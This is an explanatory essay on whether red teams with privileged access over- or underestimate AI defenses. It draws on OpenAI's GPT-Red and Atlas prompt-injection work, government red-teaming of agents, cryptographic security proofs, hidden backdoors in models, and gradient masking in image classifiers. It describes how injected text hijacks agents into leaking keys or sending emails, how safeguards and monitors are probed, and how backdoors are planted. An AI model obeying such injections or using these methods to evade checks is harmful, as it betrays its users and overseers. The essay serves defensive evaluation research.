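# Whether red teams with privileged access overestimate defenses against outside attackers

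## What does an inside attacker have that an outside attacker lacks?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find failures before anyone hostile does. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to do this, invite government institutes to help, and increasingly train other language models for the task. These red teams often have privileged access to the system they attack (the target), meaning information or control that the developer gives them but withholds from the public. A red team with such access is an inside attacker, while an outside attacker is limited to what any member of the public can see and do. Developers use the results of inside attacks to judge how a product will fare against outside ones, but this inference is less simple than it looks.

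OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) argues for privileged access. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which a language model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI was worried about prompt injection, in which text planted in a message, web page, email or file makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its rightful ones. In the company's demonstration, the user asks the agent for an out-of-office reply, but the agent finds a planted email in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

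To find such attacks, OpenAI trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that rewarded attacks that worked. While still reasoning about an attack, the model sent a draft to a simulator, which ran the target as if it had encountered the planted text while working. The simulator returned everything the target did, along with the target's reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The attacker used this to revise the draft and repeated the process several times before submitting a final version.

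OpenAI does not show users the full traces. It argued that seeing them gave its automated attacker an "asymmetric advantage" and made it more likely to stay ahead of outside adversaries. That is plausible, but OpenAI published no success rates for the attacker, with or without the traces. The company did report that the attacker found strategies absent from both its human red-teaming campaign and outside reports. This suggests that the attacker was inventive, but also that the program and the people were trying different kinds of attacks.

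In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who writes an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes prompt injection to a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Researchers also speak of direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override instructions from the business that built the product.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much larger attacker, and said it would keep the model in-house so that nobody else could use the malicious skills trained into it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training as self-play, in which the attacker and its targets learn at the same time, each from the other's progress.

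In each round of this training, the training program picks a scenario, such as a coding job or an inbox to sort, and one target from a pool. It sets where GPT-Red may insert text and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the target send a secret key to an outside address. GPT-Red drafts, tests and submits one attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the scenario's rules, and GPT-Red earns nothing for them. If the attack passes, the program inserts it and lets the target continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target does what the attacker wanted, and the target earns one if it resists and finishes its original task.

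In early experiments with a single target, attackers often settled on a narrow class of tricks. Adding targets with different strengths pushed them to probe each one for its own weaknesses. OpenAI started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, then its best model, and trained it against models up to and including GPT-5.5. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent commercial models.

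Like the Atlas attacker, GPT-Red can test drafts of an attack on the target before submitting one. It writes a draft to a file and calls a tool that runs the target on it. The tool can return the target's trajectory (the record of its steps), the probabilities the target gave to its words, and scores from other models acting as judges. Only the final submission counts toward the reward. Wallace and colleagues tested how much this helps an untrained attacker. For the same number of queries, refining one attack in sequence succeeded more often than making independent tries, and the gap widened with more queries.

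In other respects, GPT-Red's access is limited to imitate a realistic attacker. It can alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a small set of unimportant files. It cannot change the file where a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. It typically sees the user's latest message, the original content of the place where its text will go, and little else of the target's environment.

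Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, which normally means only sending inputs and reading outputs. They add that GPT-Red "sometimes" receives the target's full trajectory after an attack and "often" the token log-likelihoods, the logarithms of those word probabilities. That access is better described as grey-box, meaning partial inside knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) never states that the trajectory GPT-Red sees always includes the target's reasoning. The paper prints targets' reasoning next to many attacks, but as illustration for human readers. In the one worked example that shows GPT-Red's own test script, the script sends five variants of an attack five times each and tallies only the final answers. The paper also reports a trial against an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, in which the attacker had a description of the system and watched the tool calls of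 a simulated copy before it successfully attacked the live agent. GPT-Red's successes are therefore weak evidence about the value of reasoning traces, except in tests known to have supplied them.

### The kinds of privileged access

White-box access is the deepest kind: the model's weights, its internal states and its gradients. Take an attacker who wants the target to produce an output *y*, made up of the tokens (words or pieces of words) *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. Write *a* for the attacker's text and *x* for everything else the target reads. The target gives the desired output a probability whose logarithm is a sum over tokens:

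log p(*y* | *x*, *a*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*, *a*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *a*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *a*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The attacker wants an *a* that makes this number large. Gradients show which small changes to *a* would raise it, so the attacker doesn't have to guess what to try next. Wallace and colleagues note that attacks of this family often need white-box access and many queries, and transfer poorly to new models. Access to weights is privileged only when the developer keeps them secret, since anyone can compute gradients on a model whose weights are free to download.

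With output probabilities alone, the attacker can compute how likely the desired output is for any text it tries, but has to find improvements by trial and error. This is still far better than seeing only the answers. If a revision raises the chance of the desired output from one in a million to one in a thousand, the probabilities show a large improvement, but someone who samples ten answers before the change and ten after it will almost certainly see only refusals.

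Reasoning traces may also show an inside attacker why an attack failed. In examples that Wallace and colleagues print, GPT-5.6's trace identifies instructions injected into a tool's output and includes a decision to ignore them. An attacker who reads this knows that the instructions were poorly disguised. If the trace hadn't mentioned them, the attacker would instead need to make them more prominent. The two failures can look identical to an outside attacker. Traces help only to the extent that they reveal why an attack failed, however, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this newer model has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information.

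A target's safeguards may include other models that produce their own reasoning traces. In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began red-teaming OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute could read the reasoning of the safety monitors, the models that check conversations for forbidden content. It also had OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and details of their design. An attacker who knows exactly what the policy prohibits can write requests that fall just outside it, while an outsider would have to infer the prohibitions from refusals.

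OpenAI also switched off safeguards for UK AISI. The institute worked with "helpful-only" models, which lack some of the usual guardrails, and was able to have specific protections disabled to probe the remaining parts. This is useful because a filter that blocks every attack hides weaknesses in the model behind it, and those weaknesses matter once an attacker gets past the filter. But the success rate in such a test measures only one layer of the defense. For cyber abuse, OpenAI describes layers of trained refusals, classifiers that screen traffic, and detection after the fact. The jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card omit the production safeguards. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that leaving system-level protections out of one of their GPT-Red tests "inflates" its success compared with that of real attackers.

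An inside attacker can be exempt from account bans. OpenAI turned off account enforcement for UK AISI, so the team could fail as often as it liked. Near the end of the period of rapid fixes, finding a universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that usage monitoring would probably have caught a malicious user before they finished the attack. That seems right for someone working from a single account, but an attacker who spread the work over many accounts, or developed the attack on a different model, would raise fewer flags in any one place.

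Lastly, an inside attacker can make more queries, which is what OpenAI means when it lists computing power among its advantages. This is a difference of degree, because an outsider who plans to inject text into other people's agents can open an account and practice on their own agent, with the full product running. But the outsider pays for each try and risks a ban, while an inside attacker can send thousands of variants.

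### What outsiders have

There are many outsiders, and they have no deadline. OpenAI says the testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. A thousand people spending five hours each would match that time, though with much less expertise, and they could continue for as long as the product was on sale. They would also start from different ideas. Although GPT-Red beat human red-teamers in a direct comparison, Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it did not cover. OpenAI also feeds tactics from real attacks back into its testing of Atlas, which would be pointless if its own attacker already covered them all.

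Outsiders also attack the real deployed system, with its log-ins, settings, plug-ins and ordinary software bugs. A red team that does the same can find attacks that a narrower test would miss. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent, a released product that operates a computer for its user. Its experts found two conventional software vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless because other protections blocked their use. Then they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems open to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI's early access to the product helped it understand the architecture, but the freedom to combine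 methods made the attack possible. An attacker limited to editing one search result could not assemble such an attack, however much it could see of the model's internal workings.

Outsiders also choose their own goals, while an automated attacker needs a goal and some way to score success. This is a restriction when the attack is prompt injection. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an injection can aim at any behavior the user did not want, even an answer in the wrong language, and that no single grader covers that variety. GPT-Red's scenarios come with objectives such as stealing data, running untrusted code or deleting a directory, but more can be added. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red came upon injections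 that make an agent copy the planted text into its own emails and files, and that OpenAI then made self-copying an explicit goal of the training. An inside attacker can therefore find a danger by chance, but the systematic search for this one began after it was made a goal.

### Two ways for an estimate to be wrong

Most privileges on the insider's list raise the red team's measured success rate. If a red team that can see reasoning traces, can't be banned and has half the safeguards turned off breaks the target in 30% of scenarios, outsiders who try the same things against the full product should succeed less often. A developer who treats the 30% as a forecast will therefore underestimate the defense. OpenAI made a similar point about UK AISI, remarking that some of the failures the institute found would have been much harder for malicious users to reach. These privileges don't explain how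 a red team could overestimate a defense.

A red team with privileged access could overestimate defenses against outside attackers if it doesn't try the same things they would. Extra information guarantees a result at least as strong as an outsider's only when the insider can do everything the outsider can, and actually does it. An attacker trained for one kind of scenario, rewarded for a fixed set of goals and guided by traces may become very good at finding the failures those traces reveal and never look for others.

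Fixing the failures an inside attacker finds can turn a test that overstates the risk from outsiders into one that understates it, even if the attacker's access stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inside attacker finds 60 ways to break a target and outsiders would find 20, of which 15 are among the insider's 60. The inside test overstates the risk at first, with 60 failures against 20. If the developer then fixes those 60 and nothing else, the same inside attacker finds none on a second test, while outsiders still have 5. The repair was worth making, since it removed three quarters of the outsiders' failures, but the inside test now misses the ones that remain.

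How often attacks succeed is a separate question from which failures an attacker finds, and a repair may change the two by different amounts. The usual statistic, the attack success rate, measures only how often attacks succeed, and it has more than one meaning. Wallace and colleagues use it in one place for the share of test cases in which at least one attack works, and in another for the average over single attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt has a rate of 1% by the second measure. By the first, its rate is about 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100. Neither measure shows whether two attackers with the same rate broke the target in the same way.

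The example also assumed that a repair fixes exactly what the insider found, but real repairs may fix more or less. OpenAI repairs Atlas largely by adversarial training, which trains the target to resist successful attacks, with priority for those that currently work. The target may learn to resist planted instructions in general, which would also reduce the outsiders' 5 remaining failures, or it may learn to recognize one attacker's style. OpenAI partly allowed for this when it tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose work it had kept out of the training data, though that attacker was still automated and chosen by OpenAI.

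## If a defense withstands a stronger attacker, does it withstand a weaker one?

Keeping one automated attacker's work out of the training data tests a defense against slightly unfamiliar attacks. Cryptographers seek a stronger guarantee by assuming an attacker with more knowledge and power than they expect any real enemy to have, then trying to prove that no such attacker can succeed. If they find a proof, they conclude that weaker attackers will fail too.

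The habit goes back to 1883, when Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for an army's cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system, meaning the tables, codebooks and machines, must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, which the correspondents could change, had to stay secret. Kerckhoffs required this because so many people would carry the equipment that the enemy might capture it in any engagement. He also described a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. An officer without the key read it within hours, and an enemy who intercepted it could presumably have done the same.

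Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern reading that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should rely on few secrets and make them easy to replace. In 1949 Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, since enemies eventually find systems out. When codebreakers don't know which cipher they face, he argued, the choice of cipher can count as part of the key, with a probability for each possibility. By that reasoning, the unpublished design of an AI company's filter is a kind of key, though one that is hard to change once it leaks. Nasr and colleagues appealed to Kerckhoffs in 2025 when they tested defenses for language models.

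When Shannon called it "safe" to assume a well-informed enemy, he relied on the inference that whatever stops that enemy will also stop an ignorant one. Red teams rely on the same inference. In cryptography it is a theorem, but it requires exact definitions.

### The encryption game

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, define secrecy for such schemes by a game. A referee generates both keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The referee flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the result, called the challenge. The attacker then guesses which message it contains, and earns a score called the advantage:

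advantage = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1

An attacker's advantage is 0 if it guesses blindly and 1 if it is always right. A scheme is secure if every attacker with a realistic running time, including those nobody has thought of yet, has a negligible advantage. A running time is realistic if it grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as keys get longer.

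An attacker can always encrypt messages with the public key. In the stronger attacks, the attacker can also use a decryption service.

| Attack | Before the challenge | After the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen-plaintext (CPA) | Encrypt anything | Encrypt anything |
| Non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext (CCA1) | Encrypt anything, decrypt anything | Encrypt anything |
| Adaptive chosen-ciphertext (CCA2) | Encrypt anything, decrypt anything | Encrypt anything, decrypt anything except the challenge |

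Cryptographers call CCA1 the "lunchtime" attack, as if the attacker could use the decryption machine until its owner came back. CCA2 seems odder, since it is hard to see why an enemy would have a machine that decrypts every message except the one they care about. Bellare and colleagues concede that this rule seems artificial if taken literally, but point out that such a situation effectively arises in session key exchange protocols.

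A scheme that resists CCA2 also resists CCA1 and CPA, because an attacker who doesn't use the extra permissions is still a valid CCA2 attacker. The reverse is false. For example, a scheme that resists CPA can be altered so that decrypting one special input, which encryption never produces, returns the secret key. The altered scheme still resists CPA, because an attacker who can only encrypt can't use the flaw, but an attacker who can request a single decryption can get the key and read every message.

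The attacker's goal matters as well. Besides secrecy, Bellare and colleagues consider non-malleability, which fails if an attacker can turn a ciphertext into a different one whose message has a meaningful relation to the original, such as being larger by one. The attacker doesn't need to learn either message. Two goals and three attacks make six definitions of security, and the paper settles how each relates to every other:

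- Under any of the three attacks, a non-malleable scheme also keeps messages secret.
- Under CCA2, a scheme that keeps messages secret is also non-malleable. The attacker could simply have its altered ciphertexts decrypted, so being able to produce them adds no power.
- Secrecy under CCA1 does not guarantee non-malleability, even under CPA.
- Non-malleability under CPA does not guarantee secrecy under CCA1, and non-malleability under CCA1 does not guarantee it under CCA2.

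In the third result, a weaker attacker breaks a scheme that a stronger one could not. Bellare and colleagues prove this by building a scheme that encrypts each message twice, once as it is and once with every bit flipped, and joins the two ciphertexts. Decryption reads only the first half. An attacker with no access to decryption can swap the halves, which turns the encryption of a message into an encryption of its bit-flipped version. Yet the scheme keeps messages secret even from an attacker who could decrypt anything until receiving the ciphertext it had to break.

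Red teams face the same problem when their goals differ from those of outsiders. If a privileged attacker fails to make an agent reveal a password, an outsider might still make it delete a directory.

### Why more access cannot hurt the best attacker

For a fixed target, goal and rule for counting successes, let *S*(*A*) be the probability that attacker *A* succeeds, and let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the highest *S*(*A*) that any attacker can reach with access *a* and budget *b*. Cryptographers use functions of this form. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) defines one as the maximum advantage any attacker can achieve within given limits. It counts computing time separately from the number of encryption or decryption requests, because genuine pairs of messages and ciphertexts are typically harder to get than computing power. The distinction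 matters for language models too, since an outsider may have plenty of computing power but few accounts.

Now suppose that access *a*⁺ includes everything in *a* and something more, such as reasoning traces. Any attacker who can work with *a* can also work with *a*⁺, by ignoring the extra material. The best attacker with *a*⁺ is therefore at least as good as the best attacker with *a*:

*V*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *V*(*a*⁺, *b*)

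The same reasoning applies to a larger budget. If somebody proves that *V*(*a*⁺, *b*) is at most 1%, then no attacker with the lesser access and the same budget can succeed more than 1% of the time. This is the containment argument, and it is valid.

The hard part is proving a statement about every attacker. Cryptographers do this by reduction, showing how to convert any successful attacker into a program that does something they believe to be infeasible. For instance, Bellare and colleagues prove that non-malleability implies secrecy by converting any attacker on secrecy into an attacker on non-malleability that keeps at least half the advantage. So if no efficient attacker has a noticeable advantage against non-malleability, none has one against secrecy. No comparable reduction is known for a large language model's refusals.

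### What a red team's score does and does not bound

A red team is one attacker, or a few. Call it *R*, and call some outside attacker *O*. If both have budget *b*, the definitions give

*S*(*R*) ≤ *V*(*a*⁺, *b*)  and  *S*(*O*) ≤ *V*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *V*(*a*⁺, *b*)

Both scores have the same ceiling, but either could be the higher one. If the red team breaks the target in 2% of scenarios, the ceiling could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. A high score is more informative. If the red team succeeds in 60% of scenarios, the ceiling for inside attackers is at least 60%, although outsiders may be unable to come close to it.

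In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this gap a model's "obscurity" to an attacker. They study image classifiers, where the attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the program mislabels it. Obscurity is *L* − *L̂*, where *L* is the classifier's average loss (a measure of error) under the worst permitted change to each picture, and *L̂* is its average loss under the changes that a particular attacker finds. It is large when the model has many failures that the attacker misses, for example because of gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless without removing the failures.

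Nobody can search all the permitted changes, so nobody can measure obscurity exactly. A better attacker can show only in hindsight that the obscurity was at least a certain size. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest asking, before trusting a good score, whether the test would have found the model's failures if it had any.

### A worked example

Extra access can lower a particular attacker's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target has two groups of failures. When an attack on the "visible" group nearly works, the target's reasoning trace shows some hesitation, but a near miss on the "silent" group leaves no such clue. Each attacker has 100 independent tries per scenario and breaks the scenario if at least one works. A try at the silent group works 2% of the time for any attacker. A try at the visible group works 0.5% of the time for an attacker who can read the traces and 0.2%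 of the time for one who can't.

The outside attacker has no clues and divides its 100 tries equally between the two groups. The probability that all of them fail is 0.998⁵⁰ × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.33, so this attacker breaks 67% of scenarios. The inside attacker sees signs of progress in the traces and uses 90 tries on the visible group. Its probability of failing every time is 0.995⁹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.52, so it breaks only 48% of scenarios.

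Either attacker would do best by spending all 100 tries on the silent group, which would break 87% of scenarios. *V* is therefore 87% with or without traces, which is consistent with the containment argument. The traces made the inside attacker better at exploiting the visible group, but they also led it to spend tries there instead of on the silent group, whose failures were easier to exploit.

If the developer then repairs the visible group and nothing else, the two scores move much further apart:

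| Attacker | Tries at visible group | Tries at silent group | Scenarios broken before repair | Scenarios broken after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, no traces | 50 | 50 | 67% | 64% |
| Inside, reads traces throughout | 90 | 10 | 48% | 18% |
| Inside, reads traces for half the tries | 70 | 30 | 59% | 45% |

The developer sees the inside attacker's success fall by more than half, from 48% to 18%, while the outsider's hardly changes.

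Training like GPT-Red's, which rewards only successful attacks, should teach an attacker to stop following clues that rarely lead to a success and try the silent group instead, if that group yields more successes on the training targets. But if the visible group yielded more on those targets, the attacker may bring the habit of following clues to a new target, where it would have little chance to correct itself. In the example, the inside attacker's 100 tries average fewer than one success before the repair.

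In the table's last row, the red team takes an easy precaution. It hides the traces from its own attacker for half the tries and splits those tries equally between the two groups. The combined attacker still does worse than the outsider, but it comes much closer after the repair. Experiments would have to show whether real reasoning traces distract attackers in this way.

### When access decides everything

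None of this makes privileged access worthless. For some programs, it turns a hopeless attack into a certain one.

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) proves that no method can scramble the code of every program so thoroughly that people who have the code can learn nothing more than they would by running it. The simplest version of the proof uses two programs that contain the same two random secrets, α and β, each *k* bits long. The first program, *C*, returns β when its input is α and zeros otherwise. The second, *D*, takes a program as input, runs it on α for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

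Suppose the attacker's task is to tell whether *C* is genuine or a dummy that always returns zeros. An attacker who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can tell by running *D* on *C*'s code. With only query access, the attacker has no code to give *D* and would have to guess the secrets. If *k* is 128, a trillion guesses have a chance of about 3 in 10²⁷ of hitting α, so the genuine program and the dummy look the same to the attacker.

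Barak and colleagues then combined the two into a single program. Assuming, as most of cryptography does, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, they also constructed programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any working version. An efficient attacker with only query access learns almost nothing about that code, so an inside attacker's perfect score against such a program would be no evidence of danger from outsiders. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and nobody designs language models this way. But the theorem rules out any general argument that query access is as good as having the code.

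An outsider can also have the advantage over someone who holds the complete model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The company adds a hidden check based on digital signatures, codes that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The program treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the hidden check takes over and approves the loan. The company can then sell customers advice on which minor digits of the requested amount to change.

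Without the key, no efficient test that relies on queries can distinguish this program from the original. Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the two differ, even with a full description of the altered program. An inspector might notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't hide it, but still couldn't trigger it.

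In a second construction, for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers, the backdoor is hidden from inspection as well. The dishonest company uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and the training data. However, this backdoor is easier to copy, because its key is a fixed change that works on any input. Someone who compares one altered input with its original can find the change and reuse it.

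These results concern models that an untrusted party trained, so they are no reason to suspect a backdoor in every model. They do show that attackers can't always be ranked from weaker to stronger. The bank has the weights and the outsider doesn't, but the outsider has a key that the bank lacks. The containment argument doesn't apply here because neither one's access includes all of the other's.

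Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defense that works without finding the backdoor. It averages the program's output over many slightly altered copies of each input, so two inputs that are close enough together get almost the same output, even if the program has a backdoor. This puts an upper bound on what an attacker can do with small changes. It doesn't help against larger changes, and averaging over a wider range reduces accuracy. Like the proofs about encryption, the guarantee depends on a correct description of the attacker's abilities.

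### When the outsider is not in the model

*Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed what can happen when that description leaves something out. Ordinary servers could accidentally provide enough of a decryption service to make a chosen-ciphertext attack possible. Bleichenbacher observed that people often regarded a vulnerability to such attacks as "only a theoretical weakness", because the attacks seemed to need a device that would decrypt whatever the attacker sent.

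The protocol he studied, SSL 3.0, encrypted connections on the web. At the start of a connection, the user's software sent the server an encrypted secret in a format called PKCS #1, which began with two fixed bytes. The server decrypted the message and, if the format was wrong, sent an error alert and closed the connection. Otherwise it carried on. Anyone could therefore send a ciphertext and learn one bit about its contents, which was whether they had the right format.

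With that one bit, an attacker who had recorded somebody else's encrypted secret could recover it by sending the server mathematically related variants, because each acceptance narrowed the range in which the secret could lie. Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about 2²⁰ messages, or roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. In tests against his own simulation of a server's answers, the method needed between 300,000 and 2 million messages to recover the secret with 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys. Hal Finney checked three actual SSL servers for him. One verified only the format, and another made all the right checks but sent different alerts for different errors, so both were open to the attack. The third server's alerts revealed nothing an attacker could use.

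Bleichenbacher's attacker learned only one bit about each decryption, much less than the artificial-looking CCA2 attacker, who gets whole decrypted messages. A scheme proved secure against CCA2 would therefore have resisted his attack, but PKCS #1 was not secure even against the weaker CCA1 attacker. This is a good reason to test defenses against attackers who seem unrealistically strong, since their extra power may cover abilities that nobody thought to list.

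An attacker with more of one kind of access can still lack another kind, though. Bleichenbacher warned that even a server with identical error messages might reveal through its timing which messages were badly formatted, if it rejected those at once and verified signatures only for the rest. The encryption game doesn't model timing, so a proof about the game doesn't cover this. Bleichenbacher recommended version 2 of PKCS #1, which had a stronger theoretical basis and resisted his attack. But careless implementations of version 2 could also reveal where decryption had failed, which allowed a similar attack that needed far fewer messages.

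A red team's test environment may leave out such signals. The wording or delay of a deployed chatbot's refusal might reveal which safeguard stopped a request, while the test records only that the attack failed. The inside attacker would then see the reasoning trace but miss something any customer could observe. Limits on what the attacker may change also put the inside attacker at a disadvantage, and could have ruled out the combined attack on ChatGPT Agent.

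### When the result carries down

Suppose that a developer has tested a defense against an inside attacker with access *a*⁺ and budget *b*⁺, and wants to conclude that outsiders with access *a* and budget *b* will succeed at most a fraction ε of the time. The conclusion follows if five conditions hold:

1. The inside access includes everything that outsiders can know, observe or do, down to error messages, delays, extra accounts and any secret keys they hold.
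2. The inside budget is at least as large for each resource, and ignoring unwanted information uses up none of it. If the worry is that anyone at all will succeed, the comparison is with the combined budget of all outsiders.
3. The target in the test is the deployed system, or one that is at least as easy to break by every route open to outsiders.
4. The test covers the outsiders' goals and the scenarios they will attack, and counts as a success anything that they would.
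5. The result is an upper bound for every possible attacker with that access and budget, so that *V*(*a*⁺, *b*⁺) ≤ ε.

Then, for any outside attacker *O*,

*S*(*O*) ≤ *V*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *V*(*a*⁺, *b*⁺) ≤ ε

A developer can work towards the first four conditions by designing the test well, at least for the outsiders it can imagine. The fifth requires a proof or an exhaustive search rather than a red team's score.

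A red team can do at least as well as the outsiders who actually attack without being the best possible attacker. Suppose it runs an outsider's own method as one of several, with the outsider's full budget, and counts a scenario as broken if any of the methods works. Apart from luck, its success rate will then be at least as high as that outsider's on the same scenarios. This isn't guaranteed for methods the red team doesn't run, so the developer has to judge from past experience how often a strong attacker has missed what a weaker one found.

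## How did attackers with full access miss failures in image classifiers?

Research on image classifiers, mostly between 2016 and 2020, provides the best record of strong attackers missing failures that weaker ones found. Researchers who proposed a defense usually tested it themselves with white-box attacks and reported that it held up, but others often soon broke it. In several cases, an attacker with no access to the model's internals could have found failures that the white-box attack had missed.

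### The gradient attack

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For images, "slightly" often means that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is about 0.03, and a change that small is hard to see. Most of the experiments used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

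The attacker tries to increase the model's loss *L*, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient, written ∇*L*, lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value increased. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses it to move every pixel value a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. It then pulls back any value that has passed the limit, and repeats:

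*x*ₖ₊₁ = Proj(*x*ₖ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₖ)))

The gradient is valuable because an image has so many pixel values (3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image). Suppose changing any one value by the maximum allowed moves the loss by 0.0003, up or down depending on the direction of the change. An attacker who uses the gradient to choose the right direction for each value can raise the loss by 3,072 × 0.0003, or about 0.92. Choosing directions at random typically moves the loss by only about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel out.

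Researchers usually report the classifier's accuracy under attack, the share of test images it still labels correctly. A lower figure means a more successful attack.

### When the slope is zero

Gradient masking is easiest to see in a classifier whose input is a single number. Suppose the classifier receives a brightness *x* and computes the score 0.56 − *x*. It answers "dark" if the score is positive and "bright" if not. The input is 0.52, the correct answer is "dark", and the attacker may change the input by up to 0.05. The slope of the score is −1, so an attacker who follows the gradient increases *x* past 0.56, and the classifier wrongly answers "bright".

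Now the developer adds a defense that rounds the input to the nearest tenth before scoring it. Inputs from 0.45 up to 0.55 become 0.5 and score 0.06, while those from 0.55 up to 0.65 become 0.6 and score −0.04. The score is constant within each of these ranges, so its slope there is zero. The gradient attacker adds α × 0 to 0.52 and never moves, however many times it repeats the calculation. But an attacker who guesses at random between 0.47 and 0.57 has a 20% chance of landing at 0.55 or above on each guess, and an 89% chance of finding an error within ten guesses. The defense has also doubled the range of permitted inputs that cause an error, which now starts at 0.55 instead of 0.56.

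Blind guessing rarely works when an image has thousands of pixels. But an attacker who sees the output scores can compare inputs spaced some distance apart, and would notice that the score falls from 0.06 at input 0.52 to −0.04 at input 0.56. An attacker with no access to the target could find the input 0.57 on an undefended surrogate model and try it on the target.

### Defensive distillation

An early defense failed in much this way. A classifier's last layer, the softmax, turns a score *z* for each class into a probability:

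*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

In defensive distillation, the developer trains a network at a high "temperature" *T*, such as 100 instead of the usual 1, and uses its output probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same size at the same temperature. The developer then deploys the second network at a temperature of 1. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that this defense worked against two different gradient attacks. In the original tests, it had cut the attack success rate from about 95% to 0.5%.

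Two papers by Carlini and Wagner showed that the adversarial examples still existed. In July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* described a slightly modified white-box attack that made the network give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced stronger white-box attacks that succeeded on 100% of images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, taking no more than a few minutes per image.

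Carlini and Wagner also explained why the earlier attacks had failed. A network trained at a temperature of 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, to make up for being divided by the temperature. The average total size of its scores was 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. At a temperature of 1, the softmax turns such large scores into a probability of almost 1 for the top class. A class that trails the top one by 5 points still has a probability of about 0.7%, but one that trails by 500 has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that depends on it stops making progress. The new attacks avoided this by working on the scores before the softmax.

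Carlini and Wagner then broke the defense without using its gradients. They altered images until an ordinary MNIST network assigned very high confidence to the wrong label, then tested them on the distilled network. When that confidence was high enough, nearly all of the images worked. This transfer attack needed no queries to the target, but the ordinary network had the same design as the target, and an outsider would have had to guess that design. An earlier white-box attack on the same kind of defense had worked 0.5% of the time.

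### A model that learned to spoil the attack

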